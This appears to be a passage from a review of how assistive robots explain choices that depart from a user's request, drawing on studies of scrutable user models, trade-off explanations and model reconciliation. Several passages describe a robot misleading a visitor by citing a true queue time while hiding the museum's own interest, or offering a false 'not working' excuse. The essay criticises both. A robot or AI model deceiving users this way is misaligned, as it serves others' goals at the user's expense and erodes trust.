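| Stacking blocks | 33 | 66 | 44 | 47 |
| Making children's snacks | 49 | 55 | 52 | 48 |
| Delivering packages | 37 | 52 | 66 | 57 |
| Exploring with rovers | 48 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Operating satellites | 30 | 37 | 55 | 51 |

Asking helped Gemma in every domain but made Qwen slightly worse in four of the five. Before asking, even Qwen found every hidden goal without inventing any in only 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the domain. After asking, the average share of answers that included a goal the user did not have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

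The simulated user's answers may be partly to blame. They sometimes listed every goal outright, which made the task trivial, and were sometimes false. A real person would probably be more consistent about their wishes, though less able to list them in full. The models were also fairly small and available for anyone to download. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial models, which may well do better.

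If a robot reads out the active goals it has attributed to a user, she can reject one she doesn't have as soon as she hears it, but she will notice that the robot has missed a goal only if she compares the list with her own wishes.

### User models that people can correct

Kay calls a user model that people can inspect "scrutable". *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* (2005), a study of an office that anticipates what its occupant wants, defines scrutability as the user's ability to interrogate her user model to understand the system's behaviour. Much of the early work concerned teaching software. In *Learner Control*, Kay describes a trend towards giving students more control over the software's model of them. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* evaluated scrutable teaching pages and found that participants could generally understand how the system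 had adapted the material and how to change the adaptation, although serious difficulties remained.

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or videos, usually represent a user as a long list of numbers that nobody can read. A newer approach replaces the numbers with a short description in plain language. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes profiles in which a user can delete a dislike that the system wrongly inferred or add an interest in horror films. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found that systems using such profiles recommend about as well as existing ones, and sometimes better. Users can also enter goals that their past behaviour would not reveal, as *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) points out. A museum visitor might want to learn to like Gothic art, for example, which a robot could not infer from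 her favourites.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable profile that Meta already runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity, and the system keeps those it can tie to specific things she did. She can read some of them, remove any that are wrong and add others. The system stores her changes separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so a later inference cannot restore an interest she removed. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate.

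Guo and colleagues, who work at Meta, also measured the effect of a user's correction. They randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with progressively fewer of the features that act on a newly added interest, and checked how often matching videos arrived the same day. Removing the boost that such videos get in the ranking lowered same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points. Removing their reserved places near the top lowered it by another 11.1 points, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by another 13.7. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but all three features evidently contributed.

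An editable profile is therefore of little use unless the part of the system that makes the choice also reads the edits. The museum robot's selection rule has a built-in assumption that a visitor who likes one modern period will welcome another. The visitor could tell the robot that this assumption is wrong and still get the same tour next time. For her correction to change the tour, the designers would first have to turn the assumption into a belief about her that the rule looks up.

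Guo and colleagues measured whether the system recommended the right videos, which does not show that people were happier with them. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* cites earlier research that found edits that improved recommendations could also raise satisfaction. A readable profile can also seem complete when it isn't. Guo and colleagues note that the displayed interests are not everything the recommender has learned about a person, so a user could approve every line of her profile and still get a recommendation that none of those lines explains.

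### When users would rather not know

Some people would rather not hear what a system has worked out about them. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) compare this to ordinary manners. Someone trying to lose weight may happily tell a friend, but resent a friend who speculates about it aloud, even if the friend is right. In their first study, 149 people rated how much they agreed that Facebook should use various kinds of information to choose advertisements. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.08 for facts that users had stated about themselves and 3.11 for facts that the company had inferred.

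In a later experiment, 348 people filled in a short shopper profile and then saw an advertisement for an online art gallery. Their interest in the gallery averaged 3.10 out of 7 when a note said the advertisement was based on information they had stated, 2.96 with no note, and 2.52 when the note said the company had inferred the information. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to privacy, which mattered more to people once they knew about the inference. Doubts about accuracy do not seem to explain it, because a separate group expected both kinds of advertisement to suit them about equally well.

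The result is a warning for designers, but a robot explaining critical help is in a different position. The note told people that the company had inferred something, but not what, and gave them no way to correct it. They also had no particular need for an explanation, since nothing had gone wrong. A visitor who asked for Cubism and got Surrealism already knows that something happened to her request. If the robot doesn't tell her what it guessed, she may come up with a worse explanation herself.

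People react more warmly when they can see what a system has guessed about them and the evidence for it. Monteiro and colleagues built software that goes through a person's ChatGPT history, infers things about her and links each inference to the messages behind it. They showed 18 regular users a total of 215 inferences about themselves. On average the participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong or distorted. Others were correct, but the participants did not want the system to know them or thought them not worth knowing. The sample is small, and people willing to share their chat history for a study are probably less concerned about privacy than most.

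The same participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a study of assistants that remember past conversations, also found that users want detailed control over what the assistant keeps and how it uses it. A museum robot should therefore be ready to say whether the curators, or anyone else, will see the visitor's profile.

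The robot should also consider who is listening. Kim and colleagues recount how the American retailer Target correctly inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant, and sent her pregnancy-related coupons before her family knew. Nao gives its explanations aloud, so everyone nearby hears what it has inferred about the user. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) warns that written profiles in plain language may also reveal sensitive preferences.

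If the robot keeps quiet about a guess, the visitor is spared hearing it, but the robot still acts on it and she cannot correct it. Showing the profile on a settings page would help only the few visitors who opened it. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites earlier research in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls. The robot would do better to mention the guess that changed her tour and ask whether it was right. That is easy when the guess is about modern art. If a guess concerns her health, religion or income, and the museum would not want the robot to say it to her, the designers should not let the robot use it to choose her tour.

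## Explaining a trade-off between goals

A robot can be right about everything a visitor likes and still choose badly for her, because it may misjudge how much of one thing she would give up to get another. *Redefining User Expectations* imagines a visitor who asks for a Picasso and gets Michelangelo instead. Besides seeing the Picasso, she presumably wanted to avoid a long queue. The robot mentioned the crowd and her love of the Renaissance, but did not explain how it had weighed them against seeing the painting she asked for.

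### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the robot scores each room from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the visitor's taste. The Picasso room, which she requested, scores 1.0 but has a 40-minute wait. The Michelangelo room scores 0.7 and has a 5-minute wait. The robot takes off 0.01 for each minute of waiting:

score = match − 0.01 × minutes of waiting

Picasso: 1.0 − 0.40 = 0.60

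Michelangelo: 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65

The robot therefore recommends Michelangelo. This choice lowers the match by 0.3 but saves the visitor 35 minutes, so the two rooms would tie if each minute lowered a room's score by 0.3 ÷ 35, or about 0.0086. If each minute lowers the score by less than that, the Picasso room scores higher. At 0.008 a minute, for example, the Picasso room would score 0.68 and the Michelangelo room 0.66.

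If the robot tells her only that the Picasso room has a 40-minute wait, it leaves out the number that determined its choice, which is how much it assumed a minute was worth to her. She can't usefully dispute the length of the queue, but only she can say what her time is worth. Nobody thinks of time in hundredths of a match, so the robot has to put the assumption in everyday terms: "I assumed you would accept a room you like somewhat less to save 35 minutes." She can then reject it immediately if it is wrong.

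The program can also learn from her answer. If she would rather wait, and the other numbers are right, her penalty for each minute of waiting is below 0.0086. But the match of 0.7 is a guess, and if the true figure is below 0.65, Picasso is the better choice even with the original penalty. If she says she'd rather wait, the robot should find out whether she is patient or just doesn't care for Michelangelo, because it would need to correct a different belief in each case.

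The formula itself may also be wrong for her. If her train leaves in half an hour, she cannot see the Picasso, whatever weight the formula gives each minute. The museum robot in the pilot used its six conditions in a fixed order instead of weights.

### Comparing the choice with its alternatives

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", which for critical help usually means "rather than what I asked for". Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a way for a robot to give such explanations when it weighs several goals under uncertainty. Their robot drives through a building to deliver a package. It tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. It plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities.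 A robot driving at full speed past obstacles, for instance, has some chance of hitting one. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, where the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

C(s, a) = k₁Q₁(s, a) + k₂Q₂(s, a) + k₃Q₃(s, a)

Each Q is the amount of travel time, collisions or intrusion that the robot expects from that step, and each k is a weight, like the 0.01 in the museum example.

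To explain its plan, the robot checks for each goal whether another plan would do better on it. It sets a stricter limit on that goal, such as a shorter travel time, and searches for the plan that does best on the other goals within that limit. The alternatives it finds are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan would improve on them in one respect without being worse in another. This stops the robot from making its choice look good by comparing it with a poor one. The improvement also has to be fairly large, since people learn little from comparing two nearly identical routes.

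The robot then puts the comparison into a fixed form of words. In one case, it rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would expect 0.4 more collisions. A museum robot using the same form could say:

> "I could have taken you to the Picasso room, which suits your taste better. However, you would have waited 35 minutes longer. I decided not to do that because the better match is not worth the longer wait."

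The visitor is most likely to dispute the last sentence, and she would have a point, because the robot states its own weighting of the goals as fact. "I assumed you wouldn't think it worth the wait" would be more accurate.

Some goals, such as being non-intrusive, have no natural unit. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore have the robot report that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two, since nobody would know what a total score meant. The museum robot would similarly need to put "0.7" into words, perhaps by saying that the room covers a period the visitor loves but not the artist she asked for.

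Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people notice when a robot's priorities differ from theirs. They gave each of 99 online participants a set of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. Participants then judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available at those prices. In about half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different weights, so its plan was not the best for that person. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 participants also saw one to three alternatives with the robot's explanation.

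The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). They also raised people's confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Converting the fitted model into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives roughly the following:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's weights matched the person's | 68% correct | 89% correct |
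| Robot's weights differed from the person's | 44% correct | 75% correct |

The bottom row matters most for critical help. Without explanations, people were slightly worse than chance at noticing that a plan was wrong for them, and they were no less confident about those plans than about the others. A visitor who sees only the Michelangelo room and its short queue is in much the same position.

The participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, though, whereas a museum visitor has only a rough feeling about queues. The explanations also gave facts about other routes that the control group never saw. Those facts may account for the whole benefit, with the robot's statement that one thing was "not worth" another adding nothing. This is encouraging for designers, because it suggests that a robot can help a good deal just by describing what the visitor would have got if it had done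 as she asked.

A user may ask for a comparison the robot did not prepare. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, describes a method for answering "Why did the agent do X rather than Y?" about belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs after the event. The method uses the program's plans, their conditions and a trace of what the program did, so a designer who keeps a good decision log already has much of what it needs.

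### Goals that cannot all be met

People often don't know how much a minute matters to them until they see what they would lose by waiting. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, assume that a user's preferences are hard to elicit and do not fit a single scoring formula. Their software therefore assigns no weights to the goals and explains which ones cannot be achieved together. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, in *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, had proposed this kind of explanation for oversubscription planning, where there are more goals than the available time, fuel or money allows. If the user asks why a plan does not achieve some goal, the program names the goals she would have to give up to achieve it.

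The program uses minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together but that become achievable if any one goal is removed. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so those two goals form a minimal conflict. The set of all three goals is also unsolvable, but it is not minimal, because dropping the shopping would not resolve the conflict. Minimality keeps irrelevant goals out of the explanation. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match.

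Other conflicts are harder to spot. In Eifler and Hoffmann's delivery problem, two trucks have three units of fuel each, and the user has eleven wishes about packages and routes. If the user asks why the red truck uses the road between the café and the packing station, the program can answer that avoiding that road would mean that no single truck could carry both package 0 and package 2.

To produce such an answer, the program finds every minimal conflict that contains the goal she asked about and whose other goals are all achieved by the current plan. It then reports those other goals for each conflict. If it finds no such conflict, it tells her that she can have her goal as well. In the museum pilot, seeing the Cubism tour conflicted with the curators' ratings. The same check would have found no conflict with anything a visitor had asked for, except perhaps her preferred level of detail.

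Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested these explanations on three planning problems: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and running a Mars rover. For each problem, they compared two groups of 50 people, only one of which could ask why a plan left out a goal. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for high-scoring plans. This scoring goes against the assumption that preferences do not fit a formula, but without it participants would have had no reason to care which packages arrived.

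People with explanations found better plans for the family afternoon throughout the 30 minutes, and for the deliveries from about the fifteenth minute. They did only slightly better on the rover problem, which had 102 minimal conflicts compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, and the difference was not statistically significant. They rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 on all three problems. They also tended to be more satisfied with their results, but only one of the four satisfaction comparisons was statistically significant.

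The size of the benefit is uncertain because Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one. They could not exclude equally uninterested people from the group without explanations, so the planners in the group with explanations may have been more diligent.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' later experiment, 131 people planned a harder family afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. About half chose from a list of fixed questions and got fixed answers. The rest could type their own questions or pick from suggested ones, and a language model translated these for the planning program and put the program's answers into ordinary English. People with the language model averaged 20.8 out of a possible 27 and the others 20.5, a difference well within chance. The first group still rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, evidently because the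 wording was more fluent. Fouilhé and colleagues checked a random 100 of the questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct.

A conflict between goals explains why the robot had to drop something, but not why it dropped what the visitor asked for. If she has 45 minutes and wants to see both the Picasso and the Michelangelo, the queue makes that impossible, but the robot could drop either one. In these experiments, the user hears about the conflict and then decides for herself what to drop. A robot that has already given critical help has made that decision for her, so it also has to explain why it dropped her request and not something else.

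Online shops can present trade-offs and leave the choice to the shopper. In *Trust building with explanation interfaces*, Pu and Chen (2006) grouped recommended products by their trade-offs. A laptop shopper might see one group of machines that are cheaper but heavier than the top recommendation, and another group that are faster but more expensive. In their user study, this grouping was highly effective in building trust, and it also made people more inclined to return and saved them mental effort. A museum robot could similarly offer "rooms with a shorter wait that are less close to what you asked for" and let the visitor pick.

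A shop wants customers to trust it and intend to return, but neither shows that they bought the right laptop. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for explanations, including trust, satisfaction, persuasion and helping people make good decisions, and warn that these aims can be incompatible. Sukkerd and colleagues measured whether people could tell a good plan from a bad one, so their results are more reassuring than Pu and Chen's about whether explanations help people make good decisions.

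### Preferences as reasons

A robot can say that one thing mattered more than another without using numbers. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes three kinds of reason that people give for their actions: desires ("I wanted coffee"), beliefs ("Ann was out") and valuings, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome ("I prefer good coffee to bad"). BDI programs represent beliefs and desires but usually not valuings. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) proposed a BDI design that chooses between plans according to values, so that the agent can mention those values when it explains a decision.

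In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022) build explanations from all three kinds of reason. Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who has three ways to get coffee. The kitchen machine is free but makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann has good coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only when Ann is there. The shop has very good coffee, but Jo has to pay for it. For each option, the program stores the quality, cost and distance, and the condition that makes the option possible.

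If someone asks why Jo went to the shop, the program first says that Jo had money, which made the shop possible. It then gives any conditions that ruled out other options, such as Ann's absence. Finally, it says that Jo preferred the shop to each option that was still open, in this case the kitchen. The program therefore distinguishes between options that were unavailable and options that Jo turned down. A museum robot needs to make the same distinction. If the Picasso room is closed, the robot only has to say so, but if the room is open with a long queue, the robot has to explain why it judged the queue too long.

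The program can also explain a choice that went against its most important preference. For example, it may say that it chose worse coffee, even though quality mattered most, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. A robot using the weights in the museum example would need this kind of explanation. With each minute of waiting weighted at 0.01, the difference between a perfect match and no match equals 100 minutes of waiting, so the robot would be misleading the user if it said that waiting mattered more than art. It could accurately say, "Although your taste counts for a lot, I chose a room that suits you less well because it saves you 35 minutes."

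In Winikoff and colleagues' first study, 109 people each ranked five explanations of one of Jo's choices. They preferred explanations that combined a valuing with beliefs, or that made a specific comparison, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The bare claim that this was the best coffee available generally came last, except among people told that Jo had gone to the shop, in which case the claim was literally true. A robot guide that says "This is the best room for you today" makes the same sort of bare claim.

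The second study used a case closer to critical help. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine SAM, a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket home without being asked, although they typically walk or cycle. In its fullest explanation, SAM says that no bicycle was available, that there was money for the fare, and that the bus is quickest, "and I believe that is the most important factor for you". SAM also says that they needed a ticket to catch the bus, and that it wanted to allow them to take the bus.

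People again ranked five explanations. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that they would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link between steps, such as the need to buy a ticket before boarding, cut the odds by 69%. The favourite explanation contained only beliefs and valuings. These figures come from five explanations of a single event, and the only one with a link was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

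SAM's explanation relies on a guess about what the user values, and the guess is probably a poor one. Someone who usually walks or cycles home when she could take the bus is unlikely to care most about speed. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people whether the explanation was believable, acceptable and easy to understand, but not whether SAM was right about them. People may like a stated preference because it makes the choice seem reasonable, even when they would deny having that preference if asked.

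### Whose goals the robot weighs

Unlike the earlier examples, which involved only the user's goals, the museum robot also weighs the curators' goals. Cantucci and Falcone describe its choice as a negotiation, but the program carries this out internally, without either side taking part. Nobody told visitors in the pilot that the curators' ratings affected the choice, and Cantucci and Falcone acknowledge that a visitor could hardly have worked this out.

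The robot can test whether its explanation needs to mention the curators by choosing again without their ratings. If the choice changes, the ratings affected it, and an honest explanation has to include them. User 21 asked for Cubism and would have got it if the curators had rated every period equally highly, so the explanation for that user has to mention the ratings.

Extending the invented example shows how a robot could hide this without saying anything false. Suppose the wait for the Picasso room is only 30 minutes. Picasso now scores 0.70 and beats Michelangelo, which still scores 0.65. But the museum wants more people to see the Michelangelo room, so the program adds 0.10 to that room's score, and Michelangelo wins with 0.75. If the robot explains that the Picasso room has a 30-minute wait, it is telling the truth, and the wait did count against Picasso. The visitor will still be misled,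 because the robot would have chosen the Picasso room if it had considered only her goals. The robot should say, "Going by your taste and the wait, the Picasso room came out slightly ahead. The museum wants more people to see the Michelangelo room, and that changed my choice."

With the original 40-minute wait, Michelangelo scores highest with or without the museum's bonus, so the robot could leave the museum's wishes out of a short answer. The log should still record them in case the visitor asks whether anyone else's interests counted.

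The explanation should also make clear what kind of interest is involved. A curator's rating may be expert advice about what visitors will enjoy, or it may serve the museum, for example by moving people out of a crowded wing. A visitor can reasonably give the expert advice some weight when deciding what to see. She may also be glad to help reduce crowding, but she should know that she is doing the museum a favour.

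### Choices and errors

Being open about a trade-off can make people trust a robot somewhat less. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared how people judge a partner who harms their interests by mistake with one who does so deliberately. In a computer game, 44 students carried out two military scouting missions, following a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, although an experimenter controlled both.

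During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of the student, startling but harmless. The partner then explained it. In one mission, the partner admitted to giving wrong advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, on benevolence, which is concern for their interests, and on integrity, which is keeping to principles they find acceptable. The averages were:

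| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner's benevolence rating returned to its starting level after it admitted an error, but fell below its post-explosion level after it explained a choice. The ability rating also recovered after the error, even though the partner had just admitted a technical weakness. Some students seem to have blamed the partner's sensor rather than the partner. Students also liked the partner less after it explained a choice, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the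 human and robot partners, though both were game characters and people might react differently to a physical robot.

The comparison was not quite even, because "I failed to advise you correctly" is close to an apology, as Kox and colleagues point out, and the partner that had made a choice offered nothing similar. That partner also didn't say how much time it had saved or how great it had thought the danger was, so students could not judge whether the trade was reasonable. Every mission included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how far trust would have recovered without one.

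The fall in perceived benevolence may also have been justified. Kox and colleagues regard lower trust as a sensible response to learning that a partner will risk your safety to save time. They add that when a robot puts one value above another, people may also lose trust in its developers and the organisation using it. A museum would probably lose visitors' trust in this way if its robot sent them to the wrong rooms for the museum's benefit.

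Unfortunately, visitors might accept a false excuse from a robot giving critical help more readily than the truth. "The Cubism tour isn't working" would present the robot's choice as an error, and these results suggest that many visitors would forgive it. The honest explanation will probably be easier to accept when both goals are the visitor's own, as when the robot chooses a less closely matched tour to save her time. The partner in the experiment put the mission ahead of the student, which is more like a robot that puts the museum ahead of the visitor. Kox and colleagues did not test a partner who traded one of the student's own goals against another.

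## Choosing what to say, and whether to say it before or after acting

The full speech for user 21 has about ten elements, and a robot that has also considered queues and curators' wishes has even more to report. The robot needs a way to pick the few elements that will help the user, and these depend on what she already believes. It must also choose whether to speak before acting, while she can still stop it, or afterwards.

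### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, point out that earlier planning programs mostly explained their plans in terms of their own knowledge, which the researchers call a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the program well, but an ordinary user often has different beliefs about the task. In model reconciliation, the robot uses two models of the task, its own and its estimate of the user's. Each model lists the starting situation, the goals, and the requirements, effects and cost of every action. A plan that is best in the robot's model may look foolish to the user, so the robot corrects just enough of her beliefs to make the plan look best to her too.

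In symbols, M_R is the robot's model, M_H is the user's, and C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M. The robot's plan, π\*, is the cheapest according to M_R. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which brings one entry in M_H into line with M_R. The explanation is complete if π\* is also the cheapest plan in the corrected model:

C(π\*, M_H + E) ≤ C(π, M_H + E) for every plan π

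Among the complete explanations, the robot looks for one with the fewest corrections.

In an invented case, Anna sends a household robot to shop A for milk, but it goes to shop B. She thinks the errand takes 10 minutes at shop A and 14 at shop B. The robot knows that shop A has a 12-minute queue and that a detour on the way there adds 3 minutes.

| What the robot tells Anna | Shop A, in her view | Shop B, in her view | Which looks faster |
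|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | A |
| The detour | 13 minutes | 14 minutes | A |
| The queue | 22 minutes | 14 minutes | B |
| The queue and the detour | 25 minutes | 14 minutes | B |

The robot only has to say, "I went to shop B because there was a 12-minute queue at shop A." The detour also counts against shop A, but if the robot mentioned only the detour, Anna would still think it had wasted a minute.

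Sometimes several explanations are equally short. If the detour took 5 minutes, either fact alone would be enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which people valued such explanations differently, even though they were equivalent in theory. Anna might prefer to hear about the detour if the road will be closed for a month, because the closure will affect her own trips too.

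The same test works for the museum robot, although it follows a rule instead of looking for an optimal plan. User 21 presumably expected to get the requested tour. To understand the switch, User 21 needs to know both that the robot opens a favourite only if the curators rate it highly and that the curators give Cubism low relevance. The rule alone would not explain the switch, since most people would assume that Cubism qualifies, and the rating alone would not explain it to someone who didn't know that relevance mattered. User 21 would need more information to understand why the replacement was Surrealism.

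### Explanations that later facts undo

The shortest explanation may no longer convince the user once she learns something else. Suppose roadworks near shop B add 10 minutes to that errand, and only the robot knows. Shop B now takes 24 minutes and shop A takes 25, so B is still the right choice. The robot mentions only the queue, and Anna is satisfied because she thinks A would take 22 minutes and B 14. Then a neighbour tells her about the roadworks. She now compares 22 minutes for A with 24 for B and concludes that the robot chose badly. If the robot had mentioned both the queue and the detour, she would have compared 25 with 24 and still agreed with its choice.

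Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the robot's model can undo it, and they give a method for finding the shortest one. In their example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tucking is pointless until the robot explains that it can't drive with its arm out. But if she later learns that it also has to crouch, the plan will puzzle her again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. A monotonic explanation would have included the facts that driving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

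In the shop example, neither explanation mentions the roadworks, which are the only fact that counts against shop B. The method leaves out anything the robot doesn't need to make its plan look best, so it can make a close decision look easy. After hearing about the queue and the detour, Anna thinks the robot saved 11 minutes, when it saved only one. She might gladly have given up one minute to have the robot do as she asked. A robot giving critical help should therefore also say roughly how much better its choice was.

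Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated problems, without human participants. They randomly deleted facts from the imaginary user's model and measured how many the robot had to restore. With ten facts missing in the block-stacking and rover problems, the shortest explanations contained one to three corrections. With five missing in the delivery problems, they contained four or five, so the method does not always shorten the explanation much. The search can also be slow. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three facts missing and almost two hours with ten.

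### When the robot misjudges the user

The method assumes that the robot already has the user's model and that she can plan as well as it can. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn her model. If it gets the model wrong, it may correct the wrong belief. Suppose Anna thinks shop B takes 25 minutes, because she has only gone there the long way round. The robot believes she thinks it takes 14, so it mentions only the queue at shop A. Anna now thinks shop A takes 22 minutes and shop B takes 25, so she still thinks the robot chose the slower shop. It should have told her how long shop B really takes.

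The robot's own model may also be wrong. For example, Anna may have ordered the milk in advance, so the robot could have collected it without queuing. The formal method takes every correction from the robot's model, but Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the user could negotiate, which might lead the robot to update its own model.

If the robot isn't sure what the user believes, it can describe what would have happened if it had followed the request. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a user's question as an extra constraint on the plan. When Anna asks why the robot didn't go to shop A, the robot plans the errand again with shop A as a requirement and compares the two plans. It could then say, "Shop A would have taken 25 minutes, and shop B took 14." This works whatever Anna believed, provided she trusts the figures.

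None of these corrections will help if Anna and the robot want different things. Suppose she chose shop A because a friend works there and she wanted the robot to deliver a birthday card. No fact about queues or roads would make shop B the better choice. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that preferences could count as part of the model, so reconciliation would still apply. The robot could then say that it had been trying to save time, which would help Anna understand its choice but give her no reason to agree with it.

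The robot may know more than Anna about the queue, but not about how much the card matters to her. If it finds it has misjudged the card's importance to her, it should update its user model and apologise.

### Explaining only what is unexpected

A robot that explains everything it does soon annoys its user. Wang and colleagues, whose kitchen robot went to the dishwasher before collecting the cups, propose that a robot should explain an action only if the user would not expect it to follow the previous one. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a list N(*a*) of the actions the user would expect next. The list for opening a door might include going through it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list, so the same sequence won't be explained again.

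A robot that starts with empty lists will explain every step the first time. Designers can avoid this by filling in common sequences beforehand. They can also give each user a separate list, because the person who told the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, while her flatmate may not.

The idea is based on the same survey of 33 people that compared kinds of explanation. For each of several puzzling actions, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the statistical model used the raw ratings, it implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 89% of those who rated their surprise 3.

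These figures are rough because the 120 answers came from only 33 people. Wang and colleagues also wrote every scenario around an action likely to seem odd, so the survey can't show how often people want explanations of ordinary actions. They built the trigger into a simulated household robot but did not test with users whether it prompted explanations at the right moments.

The trigger would have to be changed to suit critical help, because it compares each action with the previous action instead of with the request. In the museum, a visitor expects a tour to open after she states her preferences. Unless the program treats "open the Surrealism tour" and "open the Cubism tour" as different actions, it will detect nothing unexpected and give no explanation.

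Its way of learning is also risky here. Suppose a visitor asks for Cubism, gets Surrealism and hears the explanation. The robot now lists Surrealism as an expected result of asking for Cubism, so it won't explain the same substitution on her next visit, even though she may have hated the first one. A robot giving critical help would do better to explain every departure from a request until the user tells it she doesn't need to hear the reason again.

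### How much to say

Most people seem to want a short explanation and the option to ask for more. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021) studied 366 people's views on whether and how robots should explain their behaviour. According to a summary in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (Nair, Rossi and Rossi), participants agreed that the robot should explain itself in every scenario. They liked concise summaries and wanted the robot to answer only a few follow-up questions.

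Nair and colleagues compared short and detailed explanations. Participants watched videos of a robot moving or folding cloth, put the clips in order and answered questions about what the robot was trying to do. The combined score ran from 0 to 8.

| What participants received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.63 |
| Short explanations throughout | 7.19 |
| Detailed explanations throughout | 5.75 |
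| Short explanations of unexpected actions only | 5.95 |
| Detailed explanations of unexpected actions only | 6.73 |

Short explanations throughout scored highest, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Only 58 of the 85 people recruited remained after quality checks, and the smallest group had six. The explanations also described what the robot was doing without giving a reason. A short one said that the robot was folding the cloth, and a detailed one said that it was taking one end of the cloth to fold it. The experiment therefore has little bearing on how fully a robot should justify a substitution.

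*What Would I Do If...?*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, did test reasons, and in a more natural setting. For four days, a robot in the entrance hall of a university building tried to start conversations with passers-by. It chose whom to greet based on how close people were, whether they were looking at it and how clearly its camera had detected them. The study included 92 people who walked up to the robot and took a short test on its tablet.

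Each participant saw a picture of the robot's latest decision. One group read only what the robot had done, such as trying to get Person A to talk. A second group also read a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual, a statement of what the robot would have done in a different situation, such as approaching Person B if Person A had been looking away. Participants then predicted what the robot would do in a similar situation. They scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

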